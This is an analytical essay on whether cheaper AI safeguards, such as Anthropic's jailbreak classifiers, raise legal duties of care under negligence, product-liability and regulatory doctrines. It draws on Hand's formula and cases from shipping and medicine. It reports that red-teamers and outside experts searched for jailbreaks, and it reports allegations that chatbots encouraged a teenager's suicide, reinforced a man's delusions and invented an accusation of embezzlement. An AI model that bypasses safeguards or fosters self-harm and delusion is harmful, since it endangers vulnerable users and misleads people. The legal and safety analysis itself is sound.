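# Whether cheaper technical safeguards change what safety standards regulators can demand

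## Safeguards, their cost, and the legal standards that refer to them

Legal standards of safety often depend on what someone could have done to prevent a harm: which precautions existed, what they cost, and how well anyone had tested them. So when a precaution gets cheaper, the standard may rise even though nobody has changed a word of the law. Courts and regulators have dealt with this possibility in shipping, car-making, medicine, data security and power tools. It now matters for artificial intelligence, where at least one important safeguard has become far cheaper within a year. (A safeguard here is any technical measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe; "precaution" and "mitigation" mean the same.)

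Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, checks conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get past the training. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers alongside the model, which are smaller models trained to spot harmful text and stop the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the classifiers raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

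A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that needs about 3.5% as much computing as the old classifiers. Much of the saving comes from a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that uses more computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the full system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month-long trial on another Claude model, the system wrongly refused about one in two thousand harmless requests.

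Suppose a different company releases a model about as capable as Claude without such a screen, and somebody uses it to make a poison gas. Must the company pay the victims because it left out a safeguard that costs 1%? Could a regulator have ordered it to install one? The question here is whether the drop in price changed what the law requires, even though it did not amend any statute. If it did change the requirements, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, might choose their projects partly for that effect.

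### What a safeguard costs an AI developer

Computing is the easiest part of the cost to measure. Sharma and colleagues list other requirements that a screen must meet before a company can use it in a commercial product. It must not delay the first word of an answer or prevent the answer from appearing as the model writes it, and it must rarely refuse a legitimate request. A service that handles a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 3,800 of them at a rate of 0.38%, and 500 at 0.05%.

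Safeguards also take engineering time. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who later worked on both classifier papers, made a rough estimate of this cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of commercial chatbots. He estimated that developing InstructGPT, the first OpenAI model to follow instructions reliably, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that effort did not depend on the model's size. A small developer may therefore pay about as much as a large one and find it a much heavier burden, which complicates any legal standard that refers to "the" cost of a safeguard.

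Delay can cost more than any of this. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic put off the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay "substantial" in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. (Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have counted the delay as a loss, though one day's trading is thin evidence.)

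Writers on AI safety call the total burden a safeguard places on an AI developer the safety tax, or alignment tax. It includes computing, delay, staff time and lost usefulness. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised it. Leike suggests measuring lost usefulness as the extra computing the safer model would need to perform as well as the unsafe one. If the safer model has to write every answer twice and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a plain model of similar size, and companies don't need a law to make them adopt a safeguard that their customers like.

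In a 2020 talk, summarised in the reference entry *Alignment tax*, Christiano separated two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping a group of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it. A legal duty is an example of the first, since it makes every developer pay at once, and the classifier work is an example of the second. If cheap safeguards do raise legal standards, a researcher who reduces the tax is also indirectly getting courts and regulators to make every developer pay what is left of it.

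The size of the safety tax depends on where a developer applies it. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 1% of tasks cost ten times the usual amount, the total cost rises by 9%. Anthropic's probe saves money in a similar way, by keeping about 94% of traffic away from the more expensive classifier. This approach depends on correctly identifying the risky cases.

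The tax may also change as models improve. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats it as varying with the technology's capability, so a safeguard could impose almost no tax on today's models and a prohibitive one on later models. Leike expected something similar, because techniques that work on current models eventually stop working on more capable ones.

### Price and maturity

A safeguard can be cheap without being ready for general use. Its maturity, which is separate from its price, depends on how thoroughly people have tested it and whether anyone besides its inventor can use it. A measure that costs almost nothing may have no good evidence that it works, or it may work very well for the company that built it while other companies are unable to use it.

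The best evidence that the classifiers worked and the evidence that a company could afford them came from two different systems. For the 2025 paper, hired testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on nearly every forbidden question. But that prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The 23.7% figure belongs to one of the later versions, which Sharma and colleagues checked with automated tests.

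The 2026 work is better in this respect because Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack the cheap design itself. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence, but it is limited. According to a footnote in the same paper, paid testing of an intermediate design also found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

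Another company could copy only part of the design. The tests covered Anthropic's own models and questions about weapons. The second-stage classifier is an adapted version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which competitors do not own, and the 2025 paper leaves out some details for security reasons. The probe reads the inner workings of the model it guards, so each developer has to train its own, and a business that only rents a model over the internet cannot train one. The general idea is easier to copy. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. This shows that a probe would need little computation on another developer's model, but not that it would catch anything.

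### Where a legal standard can come from

Five bodies of law and practice matter for what follows, and a cheaper safeguard could enter through any of them.

- Negligence is the law under which people who carelessly injure others must compensate them. It requires a standard of care, meaning the level of caution due from someone in a given position, and a court usually decides after the harm whether the defendant met it.
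- Product liability makes manufacturers answer for injuries from defective products. The defect may lie in the design itself, and then the argument often turns on whether the maker could have used a safer one.
- Agency rules come from regulators, who write them in advance for a whole industry. Some are technology-based standards, whose strictness depends on what the best existing techniques can achieve at a bearable cost.
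- Industry codes are sets of expected practices that a trade, a profession or a standards body draws up. A code of practice is voluntary in form, but regulators and courts may still use it to judge conduct.
- Statutes are laws that a legislature passes. They can name a particular measure, or they can use an elastic phrase such as "reasonable" or "state of the art" (the most advanced level of technique generally recognised at the time) and leave others to fill it in.

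If a legal standard is worded flexibly, a fall in the price of a safeguard can change what a company has to do without any vote in a legislature. But if a statute lists the required equipment, a cheaper and better device has no legal effect until somebody amends the list.

### Four views of the relation between cost and duty

Lawyers who favor economic analysis tend to expect legal duties to expand as safeguards get cheaper, as do technical researchers who hope to influence policy through their research. They reason that once a precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent (a comparison known as the Hand formula), omitting it starts to look careless, and a regulator can require it without fear of ruining the industry. If they are right, an engineer who cuts a safeguard's overhead from 24% to 1% also strengthens the legal case for requiring it.

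Others think the duty has to come first, because companies have little reason to develop or adopt a costly safeguard until somebody makes them. Advocates of binding AI regulation tend to hold this view, including Amodei, who runs a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay, proposes mandatory testing modelled on aviation, with power for the government to block a model that fails. In November 2026 Amodei called for blocking even the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as ABC News reported. Such a rule would be a technology-forcing standard, because it could demand a result before any affordable technique delivers it. The economic reason for a duty, according to Leike's essay, is that companies in a highly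 competitive market cannot afford a significant safety tax unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them. Amodei's company already spends heavily on safeguards and would gain if its rivals had to do the same. But the June essay also concedes that AI laws written as early as 2023 or 2024 might well have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main risks, since nobody yet knew what form those would take.

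More sceptical observers argue that cost is seldom the obstacle. They are often consumer advocates, or scholars of regulation who have watched agencies leave an affordable precaution optional for years. They blame patents, lobbying, lawsuits, weak agencies, or the lack of an agreed way to measure the danger. There is some support for this view in AI, where a cheaper classifier would not supply measurement methods, risk thresholds or institutions to carry out assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed and finds these three parts much less developed than the rest, although the rest depends on them.

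The last view is that duties tied to existing safeguards discourage companies from finding new ones. Economists who study innovation are the most likely to raise it. If the law requires companies to use any safeguard that is available and affordable, a company that discovers one adds to its own obligations and gives useful evidence to anyone who later sues it. It might therefore prefer not to look for safeguards, or not to disclose the ones it finds. This is narrower than the usual complaint that regulation slows innovation, which Amodei accepts in general terms, because it concerns only innovation in safeguards. Anthropic's publication of its 1% figure is slight evidence against this view, but one publication by a company that advertises its caution does not refute it.

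Each of these views can be right about some industries, and the disagreement is largely about whether cost in fact holds standards down. If regulators often leave cheap, well-tested precautions optional, that is evidence against the view that duties follow price, and research to lower the price further will do little to raise standards. When a safeguard did become compulsory, the order of events also matters. A duty imposed after the technique was working and affordable fits the idea that law follows engineering, whereas one imposed earlier, which forced companies to invent a way to comply, fits Amodei's view.

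How companies react is harder to observe, but Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author have modelled it formally. In their model, as summarised in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A developer that saves money on a safeguard can therefore spend the savings on performance rather than on more safety. Real companies can also do things the summary does not describe, such as hiding a discovery or lobbying against a rule.

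It is still unclear whether AI safeguards are proven well enough for a court or an agency to require them. Older precedents such as airbags are an imperfect guide, because people who write jailbreaks adapt to safeguards and car crashes don't. Data security is a closer comparison, since attackers there also adapt. A duty to install one particular classifier could be out of date before anyone enforced it. A duty to keep testing and replacing classifiers would last longer, but it would cost more than the 1% that made the first classifier attractive.

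## The view that courts expect a precaution once it is cheap

People who think that legal duties follow cheap safeguards usually start with a shipping case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north-east, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last good shelter before New York, in fair weather. A gale rose the next morning, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand found in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that both lost barges leaked and had pumps that failed. But the owners of the coal and the barges also blamed the tugs, because neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast.

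A naval station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tugs had left Virginia at about the same time and put into the breakwater on 8 March, and three of their captains testified that they had heard the forecasts. In the trial ruling, *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, Judge Coxe concluded that none of them would have stopped without the forecasts. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* each had their own radio on board, but neither radio worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he "certainly would have gone" in if he had heard the same reports. So the judges had unusually good evidence that working radios would have prevented the loss.

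No statute required these tugs to carry radios, since the radio law covered only steamers with fifty or more people aboard. Hand held the tug owner liable anyway. Economists teach the case for its passage on radios, which Whitney reproduces for students in *The T.J. Hooper*. Hand wrote that a suitable set was available "at small cost" and was "reasonably reliable if kept up", though he gave no price. Most other owners had not bought radios either, but Hand did not accept this as a defense, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts make the final decision, and Hand thought some precautions so important that leaving them out would be inexcusable even if the whole industry did so.

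The two judges disagreed about how common radios were. One captain told Coxe that 90% of coastwise tugs had them, and Coxe found a duty because their use was almost universal. Hand said that only one company equipped its tugs. Both may have been right, since captains had bought many of the sets themselves, but the difference affects what the case proves. On Coxe's account, the court made a lagging owner do what the rest of the trade already did, while Hand's account bases the duty much more on the radios' low cost and availability. Even Hand relied on the fact that there were some adopters, writing that "when some have thought a device necessary", a court can at least say that they were right. His remark about universal neglect went further than the case required.

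### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later Hand set out the reasoning more formally, in a dispute about an unattended barge. In January 1944 six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the barge's attendant, had been away for twenty-one hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether the bargee's employer shared the blame.

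Hand said that the owner's duty depended on three things. P is the probability that the accident will happen, L is the size of the resulting injury, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out the precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

The probability of harm, P, rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, so a precaution that is normally optional may become required. The burden of a precaution, B, includes lost freedom as well as money, since Hand pointed out that a barge must not be the bargee's prison. He held only that the company should have had someone aboard during working hours, in a busy wartime harbour in winter, unless there was a good excuse. He left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night and said that custom might settle that.

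Most real choices concern an additional precaution. The comparison is then between the added cost and the added reduction in risk:

extra B < (P before − P after) × L.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, gives a hypothetical example. A basic set of safeguards costs an AI developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advanced set costs $50 million and cuts the chance to 0.5%, and a comprehensive set costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Moving from basic to advanced costs another $40 million and removes $1 billion of expected harm, while moving from advanced to comprehensive costs another $150 million and removes $800 million. Under Hand's formula the developer owes the comprehensive set, because each upgrade costs less than the expected harm it removes.

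An invented example shows what a fall in price can do. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing, and a classifier would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster. The classifier is worth 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million a year. If it adds 24% to the computing bill it costs $240 million, and the developer may leave it out. If it adds 1% it costs $10 million, and leaving it out is negligent. (The two percentages are close to those for Anthropic's old and new classifiers. The sum ignores delay, staff time and wrongly refused requests, all of which belong in B.)

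Now keep the prices fixed and vary the probability.

| Yearly chance of disaster removed | Value of the classifier per year | Due at $240 million? | Due at $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | $50 million | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | $5 million | No | No |
| 0.01% | $0.5 million | No | No |

The fall in price changes the answer only if the chance of disaster is between 0.2% and 4.8% a year. There are no accident statistics for disasters that have never happened, so one competent expert might put the chance at 0.05% and another at 5%. If the first is right, the developer is not negligent for omitting the precaution even at the low price, and if the second is right, it was negligent even at the high price. Their estimates of P differ by a factor of 100, while B fell only 24-fold, and L may be just as hard to estimate.

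Jurors don't normally see this algebra. California's standard instruction on negligence, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A precaution's low cost is a good argument to put to them, but no cost is low enough to guarantee a finding of negligence. They also hear the case after the disaster, when it's hard to think of it as having been a one-in-a-thousand chance.

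### Reasonable alternative design

Price is a more explicit factor in product liability. In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective must show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer one the maker could have used at acceptable cost. California's instruction on weighing risks against benefits, which Ramakrishnan also reproduces, is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

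Making a safeguard cheaper and more accurate strengthens the plaintiff's position on all of the last three points. In 2010 a Boston jury held a table-saw maker liable on this kind of argument because its saw lacked a brake that stops the blade on contact with skin. The reference to the time of manufacture protects makers from liability for omitting safeguards invented later. But when a company runs an AI model as an online service and keeps updating it, it's not obvious when manufacture ends, and a plaintiff could argue that the company should have added a cheap screen even long after launch.

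It is uncertain whether product liability law covers AI models at all. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan also doubts that the idea of a design fits some of the most important failures. Developers find a model's inner settings through automated trial and error, rather than designing them as an engineer designs a brake. If a company tested a model too little, or its employees failed to watch for misuse, asking jurors to imagine "an alternative design" is a roundabout way of asking how much testing or monitoring it should have done. Product liability suits automated classifiers, the safeguard whose price has fallen most, because a classifier is easier to describe as part of the whole system's design. But the law applies only to products that are sold or distributed commercially, so a developer that uses a dangerous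 model only inside the company would escape it, however cheap the missing safeguard was.

### The eye test in Helling v. Carey

Courts treat doctors differently from tug owners. Peizer (1975) explains in *Physicians and Surgeons* that a doctor who follows the ordinary practice of the profession has usually met the legal standard, because judges and jurors can't evaluate medical technique for themselves. The two exceptions are cases where other doctors testify that the ordinary practice is bad and cases where anybody can recognise the mistake, such as a sponge left inside a patient. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State went beyond both exceptions, largely because a test was cheap.

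Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors since 1959. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. She had probably had it for ten years and had lost most of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, since at most about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, compared with 2–3% of older people. Writing for the majority in *Helling v. Carey*, Justice Hunter (1974) still held that the doctors were negligent, because the test was simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive". He quoted Hand's passage on lagging industries, and the court decided the question itself instead of leaving it to a jury.

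One pressure test is cheap, but the burden in Hand's formula is the cost of finding one case. Doctors would have to test 25,000 young patients, on average, to find one. If each test cost $5, that would come to $125,000, not counting follow-up of false alarms. Many people would pay that to save the sight of a 32-year-old, so Hand's formula may well support the ruling. Hunter did not make this comparison. He wrote instead that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40.

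Peizer's more damaging criticism is that the court misjudged the test. High pressure does not always mean glaucoma, some patients with normal pressure have the disease, and the instrument can scratch the eye. There are also many other simple, cheap tests for serious diseases, and the ruling gave doctors a reason to order all of them to protect themselves from lawsuits. Peizer adds that another Washington court had accepted a throat procedure with a 0.75% chance of perforating the oesophagus, a risk nearly 200 times greater than Helling's. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it considers only the probability of harm (P in Hand's formula), and nobody had shown that a cheap precaution would have removed the risk in the throat case.

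In *Helling v. Carey*, Justice Utter agreed with the result but disliked the reasoning. To him, a finding of negligence seemed to put moral blame on doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court would have been more candid if it had said it was holding them liable without fault.

Within about a year, the legislature responded with a 1975 statute that required patients to prove that a doctor had fallen short of the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". The committee report named *Helling* as the reason for the bill. The court largely undid the change in a second glaucoma case, *Gates v. Jensen*, in which doctors had skipped two further cheap tests on a patient with borderline eye pressure. Horowitz (1979) noted that the original bill had referred to the skill and care "practiced" by the profession, while the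 final text said "possessed". Eye doctors possessed the skill to do the tests even if they did not ordinarily use it, so the *Helling* rule survived. Two justices objected, persuasively, that this was "absolutely contrary" to what the legislature had ordered.

Practice outside Washington also seems to have changed. *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (1983) reports an increase in pressure tests on patients under 40 at two eye-care centres in Pennsylvania and Maryland after the ruling, and cites signs of a nationwide change. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this the ruling caused. Still, the court did make a cheap precaution a legal duty, against the settled custom of a profession. The ruling also provoked a statute against it, and the court overrated the precaution.

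### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence for AI

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suits against AI developers, though most scholars who have written about AI liability want to replace it. He defends it partly because it covers so much. It can apply to a company that uses a model internally, fails to protect it from thieves, or lends it to a careless partner. It also takes account of a model's benefits to people who never pay for them. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, its model would refuse too many ordinary questions. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified, so lost usefulness counts against a safeguard.

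Another argument concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example, which can choose basic, advanced or comprehensive safeguards, owns $5 billion in assets and so can't lose more than that. With the basic set, it has a 1% chance of ruin, which is an expected loss of $50 million, while the expected harm to everyone else is $2 billion. Under strict liability, which makes a developer pay however careful it was, it would stop at the basic set, because the advanced set costs $40 million more and reduces its expected losses by only $25 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes enough care pays no damages, which gives it a further reason to spend. If courts demanded the advanced set, a selfish developer would buy it for $50 million rather than spend $10 million on the basic set and face an expected loss of $50 million.

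The same example shows a limit of this argument. If courts demanded the comprehensive set at $200 million, the selfish developer would still buy the basic one and risk being held liable, at a total expected cost of $60 million. It would save money by obeying the law only if the price of the comprehensive set fell below $60 million. A cheaper safeguard can therefore matter even when the legal standard doesn't change, because more companies will find it worthwhile to comply. Ramakrishnan accepts that lawsuits can't adequately deter the largest disasters and that they give companies a reason not to investigate their own risks, and also calls for regulation before harm occurs.

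Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that negligence works only where somebody can name a precaution the developer should have taken. If a model does something dangerous that current science can neither predict nor prevent, nobody can name one. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and a British judge wrote in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground if doing so unavoidably creates a substantial risk. If that's right, a company without an affordable safeguard may still have a duty to keep its model off the market. Cheap safeguards would then make it easier both to release a model lawfully and to prove carelessness.

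Negligence law sometimes gives no remedy, however cheap the precaution was. Outside a few situations, nobody has a legal duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial or emotional harm. If a malfunctioning AI sales agent cheats a customer, the developer may owe nothing even if a one-dollar filter would have stopped it. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

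Even where a developer has a duty, the injured person has to show that the developer broke it. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. The evidence is inside the company, and few outsiders can interpret it. Many of the independent experts used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. Plaintiffs with a good case might eventually find what they need, but the expense lowers the settlement they can expect and may stop them from suing.

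The proposed solution is a malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer that a developer was careless from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. Judges could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, or that defeats a clear expectation of safety. Product liability already has a similar doctrine, and negligence law has long allowed juries to infer carelessness from accidents that don't ordinarily happen without it.

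Under this doctrine, the plaintiff would no longer have to find a cheap safeguard that the company left out, and the company would want to show that it had used the affordable ones. The doctrine would probably help plaintiffs less when a criminal tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions, because an unguarded model that answers a disguised question may not look broken. In the poison gas example, the victims would still need evidence that the company was careless, and its failure to use a classifier costing 1% would be some of the best available.

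Plaintiffs would also have to show that the classifier would have stopped this particular attack. Courts have sometimes relaxed that requirement. In a 1998 case, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Good test results for a safeguard would also help prove causation, as the tug captains' testimony did in the case over the 1928 barge losses.

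### Whether courts can judge software practice

Programmers disagree about how to write safe software, and their methods change quickly. Bryan Choi, a law professor, has argued that judges are badly placed to choose between contested methods and should ask, as they do with doctors, whether the defendant followed a practice that competent members of the field accept. Ramakrishnan counts Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) among the proposals for such a professional standard for AI developers. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin made a related complaint about self-driving cars, that trials would turn into costly arguments over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures".

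Under a professional standard, a safeguard's price would have less effect on whether developers had a duty to use it. Courts would not require a cheap classifier until enough developers had adopted it, so researchers would first have to persuade companies to use it. A whole industry could lag without penalty, which Hand refused to allow. And since only a handful of companies train the most capable models, two or three of them might settle what counts as accepted practice.

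Ramakrishnan replies to Abraham and Rabin that courts don't need to understand how a machine works internally. In car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the model, and how often people die in it. When a human driver causes a crash, courts don't examine the driver's neurons. They can also ask about an AI developer's tests, what the results showed, and who decided to go ahead.

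The reply works well for plain omissions. A jury can understand that a company ran no screen for weapons questions although a rival ran one for about 1% of its computing bill. The reply works less well for close technical choices, such as how many harmless requests a classifier may wrongly refuse before a looser setting becomes reasonable. The Washington court made a technical mistake of this kind when it misjudged how reliable the pressure test was, although it was right that the test was cheap. Expert witnesses can correct such errors if plaintiffs can find independent experts.

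### The AI injury suits so far

The first large group of suits concerns chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or fed delusions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life. Her complaints included that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, both familiar safeguards on other online services. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her main claims go ahead and treated the app as a product, at least for complaints about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Ramakrishnan takes the order as some evidence that plaintiffs with shocking facts will get to a jury. But a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether leaving out age checks was careless.

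In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related suits. The five families had sued in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. All five cases ended without a ruling on breach.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a teenager named Adam Raine allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch a day ahead of Google. They also allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing. If so, the company cut short a safeguard it had already planned, mostly to save time. Because delay is costly, this would not amount to refusing a trivial expense.

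The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that nothing stopped the conversations. This is closer to the case of the tug's radio. The detector was already running, so the remaining drawback was having to interrupt people, some of whom would have been in no danger. Ramakrishnan imagines a similar case, in which a developer fails to install readily available monitoring for signs of distress, and notes that several developers now have it. Hand relied on the same kind of fact when he pointed to the tug owners who had bought radios.

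In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI says that it took reasonable steps, built guardrails into its models, and tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". Ramakrishnan looked for a developer that had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Each developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions. Both sides are therefore arguing about which safeguards a careful company would have used, as we would expect if legal duties follow cheap safeguards. However, the filings show only what lawyers expect to persuade a court.

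Seven more complaints against OpenAI followed on a single day in November 2025, and several repeat the allegation about rushed testing. In December the estate of a woman killed by her son also sued, in *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*. The estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed the son's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that Microsoft approved the model's release through a joint safety board knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. Ramakrishnan, whose account of these suits runs to mid-2026, reports no court judgment on whether any developer's safeguards fell below the standard of care.

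A Georgia court came closer in May 2025, in a suit over reputation rather than physical injury. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against him. The judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, in part because Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done differently. A tested safeguard with a published price would have given him evidence on that point.

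## The view that regulators require what industry can already afford

Legislatures have told regulators how much weight to give to cost, so regulators can't simply apply the Hand formula. These instructions are worded differently for different hazards, and a safeguard's price is decisive under some of them but hardly matters under others.

### Four ways to count the cost

The American Clean Water Act requires factories to limit their discharges to what they could achieve with the "best available technology economically achievable". The Environmental Protection Agency works out what the best equipment in an industry can do and sets a limit that other plants of the same kind must meet. It has to consider the expense, but it doesn't have to show that the cleaner water is worth the money. The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive requires "best available techniques". A technique counts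 as available if an industry could adopt it "under economically and technically viable conditions, taking into consideration the costs and advantages". European officials therefore compare costs with benefits, although the directive doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given cost. When the EU publishes new conclusions about the best techniques for an industry, national authorities have four years to update their permits, so cheaper equipment can lead to tighter limits without a new law.

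American law on toxic substances at work gives less weight to cost. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor must protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile companies argued before the Supreme Court that the government had to compare costs and benefits before limiting cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. Justice William Brennan cited the dictionary definition of feasible, "capable of being done". In his view, Congress had already made the comparison by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it impossible. A dust limit could therefore be lawful even if its costs exceeded its benefits, as long as the industry as a whole could meet it and stay profitable.

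British safety law weighs risk against the burden of preventing it, but favours safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the side of an unsupported roadway collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that propping up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The law required the Board to do what was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said this meant weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner may omit a precaution only if that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the phrase "reasonably practicable" to nearly every employer, and an employer who relies on it must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

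The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has never fixed the ratio of cost to benefit at which a safety measure becomes grossly disproportionate. In its guidance, it cites evidence it gave to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where it suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. It also accepts in the guidance that good practice can change because a control has become cheaper, which comes close to officially stating that safety duties depend on the price of controls.

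Cost–benefit review is the hardest test for an expensive safeguard to pass. In Executive Order 12866, signed in 1993, President Clinton told American agencies to adopt a rule only if its benefits "justify its costs", unless a statute requires a different approach. White House officials check the figures for major rules. Agencies therefore make the same comparison as Hand, but for a whole industry and before an accident happens.

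### One safeguard at three prices

Suppose a safeguard prevents harm worth 30, in any currency, and engineers cut its cost from 100 to 80 and then to 20. With a disproportion factor of 3, a British employer must pay up to 90 (3 × 30) for it.

| Test | Cost 100 | Cost 80 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility, if the industry can bear 100 | Required | Required | Required |
| Feasibility, if the industry can bear only 50 | Not required | Not required | Required |
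| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Cost–benefit review | Not required | Not required | Required |

American best-available-technology rules would give much the same results as a feasibility test, provided somebody has shown that the safeguard works in practice. The European version gives no fixed answer at 100 or 80, because officials must judge whether the advantages are worth the money.

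Cutting the safeguard's price from 100 to 80 changes the result only in Britain. Cutting it from 80 to 20 changes the result under cost–benefit review, and under a feasibility test if the industry is poor. A further cut from 20 to 5 would change no result in the table, though more firms might then comply without inspections. If a feasibility rule covers a rich industry, a cheaper safeguard doesn't change the duty, because the industry already had to provide it at the original price.

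The disproportion factor matters just as much. The invented classifier is worth $50 million a year, and its cost fell from $240 million to $10 million. A factor of 3 gives the same answers as Hand's formula, requiring the classifier only after the cost fell. A factor of 10 raises the ceiling to $500 million, so the developer was already required to use the classifier when it cost $240 million.

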